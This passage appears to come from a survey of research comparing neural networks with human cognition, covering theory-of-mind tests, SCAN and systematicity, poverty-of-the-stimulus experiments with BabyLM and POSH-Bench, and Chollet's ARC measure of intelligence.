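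Kosinski published a stricter version of his test in 2024. Each of its 40 new tasks came with control stories in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get every story right to solve a task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which he compared to the performance of six-year-olds.

James Strachan and colleagues published a broader comparison that year, with 1,907 people. GPT-4 equaled or beat them on false beliefs, hints and irony, but did badly at spotting a faux pas, such as insulting someone's new curtains without knowing they're new. It would say there wasn't enough information to tell whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, it answered correctly. The published tests were probably in GPT-4's training data, a concern raised in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers therefore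 wrote new stories too, but with the same logic as the old ones. Ullman's changes are a tougher test because they reverse the correct answer.

Newer models do much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote a new story for each of Ullman's kinds of alteration, since models might have seen his. Reasoning models were consistently less affected by the changes. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the right answer more reliably, rather than reasoning about minds in a new way. That distinction matters for explaining the models, but greater reliability still addresses Ullman's complaint, which was that they were unreliable.

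In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), language models estimated the probability that a person would look for an object in a blue container when she believed it was there but it was really in a red one. GPT-5 put the probability at almost 100%, while GPT-4o-mini put it between 12% and 35%. Adults tend to be swayed by their own knowledge of where the object is. GPT-5 wasn't, so its answers were more accurate than people's but less like theirs.

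GPT-5 can take others' beliefs into account when planning, as well as report them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would lead others to believe certain things, without persuading them through conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and beat the human participants, though the context affected its performance more than theirs.

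It's therefore hard to maintain that language models can't learn to pass these tests, and Ullman's alterations no longer reliably make the best models fail. The efficiency claim is better supported, because current models still train on far more words than a child hears. But a four-year-old has also spent four years among people, and that experience may substitute for a lot of text.

### Children's tests for models that see

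Some researchers now test models of images and text with tasks that psychologists designed for children. Yijiang Li and colleagues (2025) adapted tests of twelve early abilities. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) mentions a few of these tests, including the three-mountain task, in which a child must work out what someone on the other side of a model landscape can see. Li and colleagues found, across more than 200 models, that greater size improved simple abilities less than advanced ones, and sometimes not at all. This is unusually direct evidence against relying on scale, though it concerns the models of early 2025. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) extends this work by comparing models with children on the same kinds of cognitive tasks.

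Other researchers vary the training data. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) trained 16 models and tested them on DevBench, a set of language tasks based on child development. Models did better, and more like people, when the words in their training data matched what was in view. In recordings of family life, people often talk about things that are out of view, so how much a model can learn about words from an hour of video depends heavily on what the people in it are talking about.

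## 2018–2026: Testing whether networks combine known parts in new ways

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks don't explain why thought is systematic, but they didn't test any. Brenden Lake, one of the critics of the Atari network DQN, and Marco Baroni, then at Facebook, ran such a test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). Anyone who learns a new verb, say "dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Lake and Baroni tested whether neural networks could do the same.

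### The SCAN test

Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 English words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions:

jump → JUMP
jump left → LTURN JUMP
jump thrice → JUMP JUMP JUMP
jump around right → RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP

Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks that were then the leading method for machine translation. Each network read a command one word at a time and wrote out the actions one at a time. How well the networks did depended on which commands were missing from the training set.

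When a random fifth of the commands was held out for testing, the best network got 99.8% of that fifth right. Training on only 4% of the commands, about 840, was enough to get roughly 93% right. The networks weren't just memorizing, but random sampling made the test much easier, because the training commands contained nearly every part of the test commands in some other combination.

Lake and Baroni then trained the networks on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. This rose to 60.2% when it was given the correct length of each answer, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

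The test closest to "dax" used the verb "jump". The networks were trained on "jump" only on its own, but on every command for the other verbs, such as "run twice". They failed almost completely on longer commands containing "jump". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up, traces this to the way the networks represent words. A network stores each word as a vector and uses similar vectors in similar ways. Nothing in the training moved the vector for "jump" toward those for "run" and "look", so what the network had learned about "run twice" didn't carry over to "jump twice".

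Researchers have since found several ways to pass the test. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) lists specialized network designs, different representations and extra training examples, among others. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google instead prompted a language model with 14 worked examples and had it break each command into shorter ones, which it translated first. It got at least 99% right, even on the long commands, compared with 16% using ordinary step-by-step prompting.

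These successes didn't end the dispute, because they tested something different. Lake and Baroni wanted to know whether a learner that has seen a verb only on its own can use it everywhere. A language model has seen "jump" in countless sentences before it takes the test, and Zhou and his colleagues had also shown it how to divide up the commands. Even a high score on SCAN might not answer Lake and Baroni's question. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the test doesn't necessarily require strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

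### Practice on invented languages

Six years later Lake and Baroni returned with a training method that they thought answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, call it meta-learning for compositionality. The network is a standard transformer with no symbolic parts, but it trains on a stream of tiny invented languages instead of one large one. With colors filled in, a training item might be:

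dax → red
fep → blue
kiki → green
dax blicket → red red red
fep blicket → blue blue blue
kiki blicket → ?

The software joins all this into a single string, with the question first, and feeds it to the transformer. The right answer is "green green green", because "blicket" means "repeat the color before this three times". The next item comes from another language, where "blicket" may be a color and "dax" an instruction to swap the words on either side. Memorizing what "blicket" means doesn't help, so the network has to work out the meanings from the examples in each item. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network gets a language that wasn't in its training data, much as a language model gets a new task through a few examples in its prompt.

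Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples from one such language and asked them 10 questions. They compared the answers with samples from the network:

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave each word exactly one color | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The similar scores are less impressive than they look, because Lake and Baroni had trained the network on a mixture of correct answers and typical human mistakes, in about the proportions they had seen in people. The network's most probable answers were a better test, and in the best of ten training runs they were all correct. GPT-4, which had far more training, scored 58% on the task.

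A version of the method also solved the "jump" test, with an error rate under 1%. During training, Lake and Baroni kept swapping word meanings, so the network practiced using verbs whose meanings it had just been given. They tested the method on new words and word combinations rather than new sentence structures.

### What Goodale and Mascarenhas changed

Goodale and Mascarenhas took a network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic and asked it different questions about the same kind of language. The language has three instructions. "Thrice" repeats a color three times, "X surround Y" gives X Y X, and "X after Y" gives Y first and then X. One of their questions amounts to this:

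red surround green after green thrice

The answer is green green green red green red. The examples show the word for green only by itself, as with "jump" in SCAN. The network could answer the same question with "green" in place of "red", but over all the ways of assigning words to colors, it got this version right only 46% of the time. Accepting answers based on another grouping of the words raises that to 70%. When the examples were shuffled, as Lake suggested, the two figures rose to 64% and 86%. This improvement doesn't support the claim that the network is systematic, since the order of the examples shouldn't matter to a systematic learner. Out of 100 randomly generated questions, the network answered 51 correctly under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

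The network's accuracy depended on the choice of color, which shouldn't matter either. It got 62% right when green was the color that the examples showed only by itself, and 16% right when that color was yellow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rules. In training, every instruction had produced between two and eight colors. The network could learn "repeat three times" from the examples but not "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once", which only requires copying. They also trained new networks without rules of length four. These networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat a color four times, even though their training included rules of lengths three and five.

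Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't give these questions to people, but they suspect that people would do much better. That seems very likely for "repeat four times" but less clear for the longer questions, since people got about a fifth of the original ones wrong. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue more broadly that networks combine ideas about as well as people do when both face the same standards, and that the remaining gap is "smaller than ever before". They also concede that a misspelling or a change in capitalization can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer, which is not very systematic behavior.

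Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even a perfect score wouldn't have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain why minds are systematic. Lake and Baroni don't say how their training guarantees that a network will be systematic. The networks trained without examples of length four suggest that it doesn't, because the omission left a gap in their ability.

Lake and Baroni's best answer is that children may get similar practice from the many tasks that require them to recombine what they know. People would then be systematic because their languages and tasks are. That would be an explanation, but it needs evidence about children, and Lake and Baroni say that they modeled adults' skills rather than how adults acquired them. It also does not explain why the languages are systematic.

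### More data or more combinations?

The networks in these experiments were small, and early tests of whether more data or larger models would help had mixed results. *-CFQ* (2020) found that more training data kept helping with new combinations of known parts, but these combinations remained difficult at every training set size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues that varied model size instead. Larger models did no better, and sometimes worse, when trained further on the task. Performance did improve with size when the models were given examples in the prompt, but smaller models with the extra training still did better.

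A more favorable result came from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built tasks out of modules, each of which is a table of weights for a tiny network. To make a task, they picked up to three of 16 modules, multiplied each by a strength, and added them:

task weights = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + z₃Θ₃

The Θ's are the modules and the z's are their strengths. An ordinary network then had to predict the tiny network's output from its input and a description of the task. Redhardt and colleagues tested the ordinary network on combinations left out of training. Its R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six kinds of description, including verbal instructions and worked examples. (An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.) With enough data, larger networks did consistently better, even though they can also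 memorize more.

The number of combinations suggests why. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32. A network that memorizes needs room for every combination, so doubling the modules means it needs about nine times as much room. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network that composes the modules can reach any given accuracy with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, so doubling the modules at most roughly doubles the units it needs.

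The training tasks must include every module, and no group of modules may be kept entirely separate from the rest. SCAN's "jump" test breaks the second condition because "jump" never appears with any other word in training. The result therefore gives no reason to expect larger networks of the same kind to pass that test, although people can do the equivalent with "dax". The paper's first version had the bolder title *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the "can" in the later title is an improvement.

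Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separately varied the number of training images and the number of ways object properties were paired in them. They trained networks to name two properties of an object, such as its shape and color, and tested them on pairings that weren't in the training images. When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one pairing, networks trained on four times as many images were still 60 to 80 percentage points less accurate on new pairings than on familiar ones. Adding pairings helped much more. Networks trained on more than 75% of the possible pairings got over 90% of the new ones right on most of the datasets.

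The experiment with extra images is a rather harsh test of scale. If every red object in training is a square and every square is red, a network can't learn from the labels which feature is the color, and more red squares won't help. But the requirement of 75% is still a problem for anyone who hopes larger collections will be enough. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, many plausible pairs such as "melted apple" are rare or missing. CLIP and DINO, two widely used vision models trained on large collections, did better on new pairings than a network trained from scratch, but they also improved when the researchers gave them more pairings to learn from.

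These two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Redhardt and colleagues scale up the data by adding different tasks rather than more examples of the same tasks, and Uselis and colleagues also find that new combinations help. Collecting more text or images from the internet usually adds both repeats and new combinations, so it can improve a model's ability to recombine known parts, though not efficiently.

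The visual experiments provide less evidence that larger networks are better at combining known parts. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained networks to move, rotate and otherwise change shapes on a grid, using 28 basic operations. The networks did well on familiar sequences of operations but consistently failed on new ones, and making them larger didn't help much. However, these networks had only about a million parameters, while Redhardt and colleagues used networks with up to tens of millions.

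### Symbols inside the vectors

If a network recombines familiar parts, it may have built something like symbols internally, as Marcus's argument about variables implies. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for tensor products, the scheme that Smolensky, a co-author, had proposed for binding words to their roles in a sentence.

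1. Guess which parts and roles a vector encodes. If a network reverses the list Q M Z, the parts are the letters, and the role of Q might be "first from the left, third from the right".
2. Fit a formula to the network's vectors:

vector ≈ W(part₁ ⊗ role₁ + part₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + b

Training sets the vectors for the parts and roles, along with W and b, which stretch and shift the result to match the network's coordinates.

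3. Put the formula's vectors in place of the network's, and see whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

For ten networks trained to reverse lists, the substitute worked at least 99.98% of the time. It failed when the formula gave every letter the same role and so recorded which letters were present but not their order.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen3. They took the vector for the period at the end of a sentence and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from it. When given the formula's vectors instead, the network perfectly reconstructed sentences like "The spy helped the poet". This shows that the vectors contain the structure, but not that the language models use it.

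They got better evidence about use from GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with public weights. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar, they replaced its vectors for the input at every layer, and its accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. They also edited single parts of the vectors. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. If they subtracted the vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position", it should answer −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. They also moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and GPT-OSS then processed the sentence as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

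McCoy and colleagues tested whether the models have a general way to bind words to roles or store a separate vector for every pairing, such as "spy as subject". They left some pairings out when they fitted the formula. It still predicted the vectors for those pairings well above chance in nearly all the models and tasks, though not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic. That would be very unlikely if the models stored each pairing separately.

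McCoy and colleagues reject the idea that networks make symbols unnecessary, since networks without built-in symbols develop something very like them. They also reject the idea that networks simply implement a symbolic system, because the match is only approximate. They call the position in between "limitivism", meaning that networks approach a symbolic system without quite becoming one. The 90.3% isn't strong evidence for this, since the shortfall could come from flaws in the formula. But for longer sentences, the separate network reconstructed 71% from GPT-OSS's own vectors in a middle layer and 96% from the formula's, even though it had trained only on GPT-OSS's. This suggests that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and that the formula removes some of the noise.

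The method is limited because the researchers have to guess the roles in advance, the tasks use sentences and problems built from templates, and the formula describes the vectors but not how the model computes them.

Even so, these results weaken one of the objections that Goodale and Mascarenhas take from Fodor. Fodor and McLaughlin had said that nothing requires a network to use tensor products. That is still true, but McCoy and colleagues found the same kind of structure in three quite different network designs and in seven language models that weren't designed to have it. If training regularly leads networks to this structure, that begins to explain why they are often systematic. It doesn't yet explain why people are, because the language models learned from text written by people who were already systematic.

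Orderly structure inside a network also doesn't guarantee that the network will behave well. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier networks that were trained on the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may build orderly vectors only for the combinations it has trained on. In one older word model, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to the vector for "queen". But if the training text had never included "queen", training could not have put its vector in the right place.

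## 2018–2026: Testing whether networks learn grammar from as little language as a child hears

A model trained on trillions of words can't settle whether children need innate grammar. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about what a learner can work out from the language a child hears, and a large model may succeed only because it has had so much more. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the grammatical sentence over 90% of the time in every part of a test that Yang and colleagues built from the argument's standard examples. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on English parasitic gaps, two-gap sentences like "Guess which politician your interest in clearly appeals to", which Everaert and colleagues thought statistical approaches couldn't handle. Such results count against the claim that networks can't learn this grammar, but testing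 whether they need more language than children do requires training them on no more than a child hears.

Estimates of how much language a child hears differ. Yang and colleagues cite three for the first five years: 15 to 55 million words, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, assume about 30,000 words a day, or 11 million a year. At that rate, GPT-2's training data amounted to 730 years of language.

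### Choosing between two sentences

Most of these experiments use minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. The network should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The most widely used collection, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". Individual people agree with BLiMP's answers a little under 90% of the time, and a group's pooled answers agree 96% of the time.

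Hao points out that ranking two sentences is easier than knowing that one of them is wrong. A child has to give up an incorrect rule, while a network only has to assign the sentences that rule produces a lower probability than the alternatives. The bad sentence may also contain a mistake the network was unlikely to make anyway. Only a learner that moves auxiliaries would be likely to produce "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?" Most language models don't move words, so preferring the correct question isn't strong evidence that they know the rule.

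### Questions

In 2018 and 2020, Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen published experiments on turning statements into questions. In this kind of test, the training examples fit both the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule. The test statements separate them:

Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike.

The main-clause rule gives "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" The first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Networks that built sentences as trees followed the main-clause rule better. According to Yang and colleagues, networks without this built-in structure failed.

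Those networks hadn't trained on anything like a child's input. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and the same three researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, on about nine million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, report that the transformer favored the main-clause rule in 26% of cases and the LSTM in 15%, so both leaned toward the rule that children don't use. The comparison is harsh on the networks, though, because nine million words is less than a year of listening, and the youngest children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment were already three.

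Other researchers got better results by training networks longer, having them predict the next word instead of converting sentences, or giving them information about meaning. Most of these studies used artificial text, so they provide little evidence about what a child could learn from real speech.

### Gaps and islands

Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy studied a different part of grammar, with pairs like this one (linguists mark ungrammatical sentences with an asterisk):

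I know who you talked with yesterday.
*I know who you talked with Mary yesterday.

"Who" needs a gap later in the sentence, such as the one after "trust" in "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" But some phrases, which linguists call islands, don't allow a gap inside them. "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is ungrammatical because the gap is inside the "after" phrase. Children are sensitive to some islands by about age three, although nobody tells them that such questions are wrong. Wilcox and his colleagues found that several networks had learned both the link between "who" and its gap and many of the limits on it. They concluded in 2024 that this part of grammar doesn't support the poverty of the stimulus argument.

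Lan and colleagues replied with cases where a second gap rescues the first:

Which article did you file without reading?
*Which article did you file the report without reading?

Which article did you file and read?
*Which article did you file and read the report?

The first pair involves a parasitic gap. In the second, the question word has to leave a gap on both sides of "and", a pattern linguists call across-the-board movement. A learner who has concluded that gaps never occur inside islands will wrongly reject the grammatical sentences.

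Lan and colleagues generated thousands of test items for each construction. One set for parasitic gaps was:

(1) I know who John's talking to is about to annoy soon.
(2) *I know who John's talking to is about to annoy you soon.
(3) *I know that John's talking to Mary is about to annoy soon.
(4) I know that John's talking to Mary is about to annoy you soon.

They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of a word's probability, so a less expected word has a higher value. On the stricter measure, "soon" in (1) must have lower surprisal than "you" in (2). GPT-2 managed this for only 5.6% of the items. But "you" is a common word after "annoy" whatever comes before it, so Lan and colleagues also asked whether "who" shifts the balance toward a gap:

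(surprisal of "you" in 2 − surprisal of "soon" in 1) − (surprisal of "you" in 4 − surprisal of "soon" in 3) > 0

If the four values are 3, 7, 2 and 9 bits, the first bracket is −4, so the model fails the stricter test. The second bracket is −7, so the difference is +3 and the model passes the looser test. GPT-2 passed the looser test on 68.8% of the items. It often adjusted in the right direction, but seldom by enough to pass the stricter test.

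Yedetore's networks, trained on nine million words, also did badly. On parasitic gaps, the transformer scored 31% and the LSTM 49%. On across-the-board movement, the transformer scored 69% and the LSTM 21%.

A network might fail because it learns badly or because its training text contains too little evidence. To separate these explanations, Lan and colleagues added extra examples of the two constructions to the training text and retrained one of the models. It improved considerably, so the original text had contained too little evidence for that network, which they take as tentative support for the poverty argument. They use networks as stand-ins for a good learner with no special preparation for grammar, without claiming that networks learn as children do, and they admit that nobody knows how neutral the networks are. Still, developers have spent decades making networks better at language,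 so any hidden bias is more likely to help than to hurt. The approach is sensible, though a better learner might need fewer examples.

Some of the failure came from the test sentences. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, noticed that "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to", which gives the sentence a different structure. Removing such items raised GPT-2's scores only to 7% and 73%. On ten new sentences like "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", it scored 60% and 80%, but with so few items, the 60% is only six correct answers. Even a perfect score wouldn't have refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because GPT-2 was trained on 730 years' worth of text.

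### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023 an annual competition called BabyLM has invited researchers to train the best model they can on 100 million words, or on 10 million in a smaller division. The organizers supply a mixture of speech to children, other conversation, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may use their own text instead.

Among winning models trained on 100 million words, GPT-BERT has the best BLiMP score, 86% in 2024, according to Bazin and colleagues. The best score for a winning model trained on 10 million words is about 80%. Individual people don't score much higher, so learning ordinary grammar such as agreement no longer seems to require trillions of words. But BLiMP mostly tests common patterns, while the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about rare ones.

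GPT-BERT also had advantages that a child doesn't. It trained partly by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, while a listener hears words in order. A model with GPT-2's design, which predicts only forward, reached 75% after training on 100 million words. Early entrants could also train on their text as many times as they liked. The organizers found that more computation correlated with better scores, and in 2025 they limited entrants to about ten passes. That year's winner with 100 million words scored 77%, and the new limit may partly explain why it scored no higher. Ten passes over 100 million words still expose a model to a billion words, and Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, acknowledge that children don't hear their input repeated.

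The first competition also tested inductive bias directly, by measuring whether networks generalized from surface features, such as whether "the" comes before "a", or from grammatical ones, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Scores could range from −1 (always surface) to 1 (always grammatical). The winning design scored −0.01 after 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million, by which point a child would be well past kindergarten. Most entries scored below zero.

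The fourth competition, in 2026, adds a division for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. It drops the separate divisions for models that learn from pictures or from interaction with another model, because no entry in either had beaten the models trained on text alone. Entrants may still use both methods. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists this round's tests, which include comparisons with people's reading times and with the ages at which children learn words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the public leaderboard was 80.75% on May 6, before entries closed. The organizers scheduled the workshop for late October in Budapest.

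### Taking the evidence out

Researchers can test whether a network needs rare sentences by deleting them from its training text, which they can't determine by counting the sentences. In 2024 Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed a rare English construction from the training text and found that language models still partly learned it, helped by related, more common constructions. Abhinav Patil and colleagues got similar results that year for several parts of grammar, though with text written for adults.

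Yang and colleagues applied the method to language more like a child's. Their test, POSH-Bench, has 4,500 pairs covering four standard examples of the poverty argument:

- **Questions:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" rather than a version that moves the wrong auxiliary.
- **Islands:** "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" rather than "*Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Reflexives:** "The boy said the girl likes herself" rather than "*The boy said the girl likes himself".
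- **"Wanna":** "When do you wanna laugh?" rather than "*Who do you wanna laugh?"

The last one is odd because English speakers say "Who do you wanna kiss?" but don't contract "want to" when "who" stands for the person laughing.

The training sets had 10, 30 and 50 million words, to cover the range of estimates for how much language children have heard by age five. About three-quarters of each set was transcribed speech. Another set, of 100 million words, represented what children have heard by early adolescence. Yang and colleagues removed the sentences that directly favor the right rule for questions and for reflexives from the three smaller sets. The reflexive sentences were even rarer, at 0.067% of the total. The other two examples had no such sentences to remove. The researchers then checked 1,000 likely candidates for each rule by hand and found that they had missed none for questions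 and six for reflexives.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that a transformer got right, averaged over three training runs. The last column is for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the previous four.

| | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M (nothing removed) | 5-gram, 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 72 | 82 | 58 |
| Questions | 56 | 55 | 54 | 52 | 61 |
| Reflexives | 53 | 58 | 65 | 73 | 45 |
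| "Wanna" | 78 | 70 | 85 | 92 | 77 |

With 10 million words, the transformer was above chance on all four. Yang and colleagues conclude that it can extract facts about sentence structure from indirect evidence alone. The table supports this conclusion less well than they suggest. On questions and "wanna", the 5-gram model, which can't represent the structure of a long sentence, did about as well or better at 10 million words, so the transformer's scores there may come from local word patterns. Its results on islands and reflexives are better evidence but uneven. At 10 million words, it got 94% right for one kind of island and 37% for another.

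Putting the deleted sentences back at their natural frequency made little difference, although linguists have argued for decades about how often children hear them. With 50 million words, the score for questions was 53.8% without the sentences and 54.1% with them, and the score for reflexives fell from 65% to 62%.

More text helped overall, but on questions the transformer stayed near chance up to 100 million words. Children improve much faster. In earlier experiments that Yang and colleagues collected, children's accuracy on reflexives rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89% at six, a period in which a child might hear about 20 million words. On questions it rose from 38% to 80% before age six, though the low starting figure includes mistakes other than moving the wrong auxiliary. The children had to act out sentences or produce their own, so their percentages aren't directly comparable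 with the networks', but this doesn't easily explain the difference in how quickly they improve.

The choice of test can also change the result. Using a stricter test, Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text failed to learn two kinds of island on which Yang and colleagues' transformer did well.

### Adding biases

If children do better because they start with useful biases, adding such biases to a network should help. Yang and colleagues tested three such biases in networks trained on 10 million words.

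One network first practiced on strings of matched brackets, which have nested structure but no words. Another used automatic diagrams of the training sentences, which steered its attention toward words that were grammatically close. A third began with a preference for recent words, to imitate a young child's limited memory. It subtracted a penalty from each attention score:

penalty = distance back × 0.6ᵗ

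Here t is the number of passes through the text. For a word five places back, the penalty falls from 3 at t = 1 to about 0.03 at t = 10, so the network gradually uses more of the sentence.

The diagrams helped most on BLiMP and similar collections, and also helped with questions and reflexives. Bracket practice combined with the memory limit helped with islands. No single bias helped with everything, and the differences on POSH-Bench as a whole were small. These results are a problem for both sides, because general learning didn't match children, and neither did a network given sentence diagrams, which are much more grammatical help than most nativists think children get. Yang and colleagues suggest that several biases may have to work together, or that other ways of building them in would work better.

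### Which step of the argument is weaker?

Bazin and colleagues reviewed these experiments in September 2026 and concluded that they don't refute the poverty argument, although Piantadosi and others had claimed that language models do. The experiments don't prove that innate grammar is necessary either. The review adds no new experiments, but it makes BabyLM's good scores on ordinary grammar harder to cite as an answer to an argument about rare sentences.

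It also questions whether the training text is childlike in any useful sense. Researchers disagree about how much of it should be speech to children, but the proportion seems to make little difference to the networks. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia scored 61% on BLiMP. Bazin and colleagues think this suggests that networks and children learn differently. That may be right, but children in some communities learn to talk despite hearing very little speech addressed to them, so it isn't clear that the proportion matters much to children either.

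The second step in Pullum and Scholz's version of the argument is the one that has weakened. It says that a learner relying on data alone can never learn anything for which it lacks crucial evidence. Networks have partly learned rare constructions after researchers removed direct examples from the training data, so what counts as crucial evidence is much less obvious than the argument assumes.

The third step, that children learn things for which they lack crucial evidence, still holds in a weaker form. Children reliably learn the rule for questions, while these networks perform close to chance after training on a similar amount of language. Something in how children learn, or in experience that the transcripts leave out, must explain the difference. It can't be only that children see what people are talking about, because blind children learn language too. But Chomsky's version of the argument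 requires the explanation to be specific to grammar, and the experiments don't show that it is.

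## 2019–2026: Intelligence as efficient learning, and the ARC tests

The grammar experiments test how much language a network needs to match a child. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought that the less a learner needs in order to learn, the more intelligent it is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he complained that AI researchers were instead measuring skill, which developers can "buy" in two ways.

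One way is to build in knowledge of the task. IBM's engineers did this with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but was useful only for similar board games. The other is to supply enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being able to play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

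Chollet's extreme case is a table that pairs game situations with good moves. In a new situation, a program using the table finds the most similar entry and copies its move. With enough entries, it could master any video game and still be unable to play a different one. He thought that the neural networks of 2019 worked much like this table. Playing chess well is good evidence that a person is intelligent, because the person must have learned the game. A machine may have reached the same level in another way, so its skill isn't good evidence of intelligence.

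### Efficiency as a formula

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight for the tasks that people value more. The terms are:

- **Skill:** how well the system does the task after training.
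- **Priors:** how much of the solution the system contains before training.
- **Experience:** how much relevant information, new to the system, it receives during training. Repetition adds to this only if the system was too slow to absorb the information the first time.
- **Generalization difficulty:** how much of the solution is missing both from the system's starting knowledge and from the simplest program that handles the training examples.

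Chollet measures the last three as fractions of the shortest program that solves the task.

Suppose that Ana and Ben are learning a new card game, and that the shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits (binary digits) long. Both start with 200 of those bits, because they know how cards work. Ana gets another 200 from a few hands and has to work out the other 600 for herself. Ben plays hundreds of hands, which give him 600 bits and leave him only 200 to work out. They end up equally good, so give both a skill of 1:

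Ana: 1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5
Ben: 1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25

Ana and Ben would score the same on a test of skill, but Ana scores six times as high as Ben on learning efficiency. A program whose developer had built in the whole solution would score zero on efficiency, because it would have nothing left to work out.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real task, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves it. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes the definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiently. Chollet didn't claim that it does. He wanted a definition that would give researchers a better goal than winning games.

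### Colored grids

His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), keeps priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone, then measures skill. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids, each pair showing a grid before and after some change. The test-taker then gets one more "before" grid and has to produce the "after" grid, with the right size and every cell correct. Chollet allowed three tries.

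In one of his puzzles, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. Reduced to a single row, it might look like this:

R · · · B → · · · R B
R · B · · → · R B · ·
· R · · B → ?

The answer is · · · R B. In other puzzles, the solver must pick out the object that appears most often, or draw a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle.

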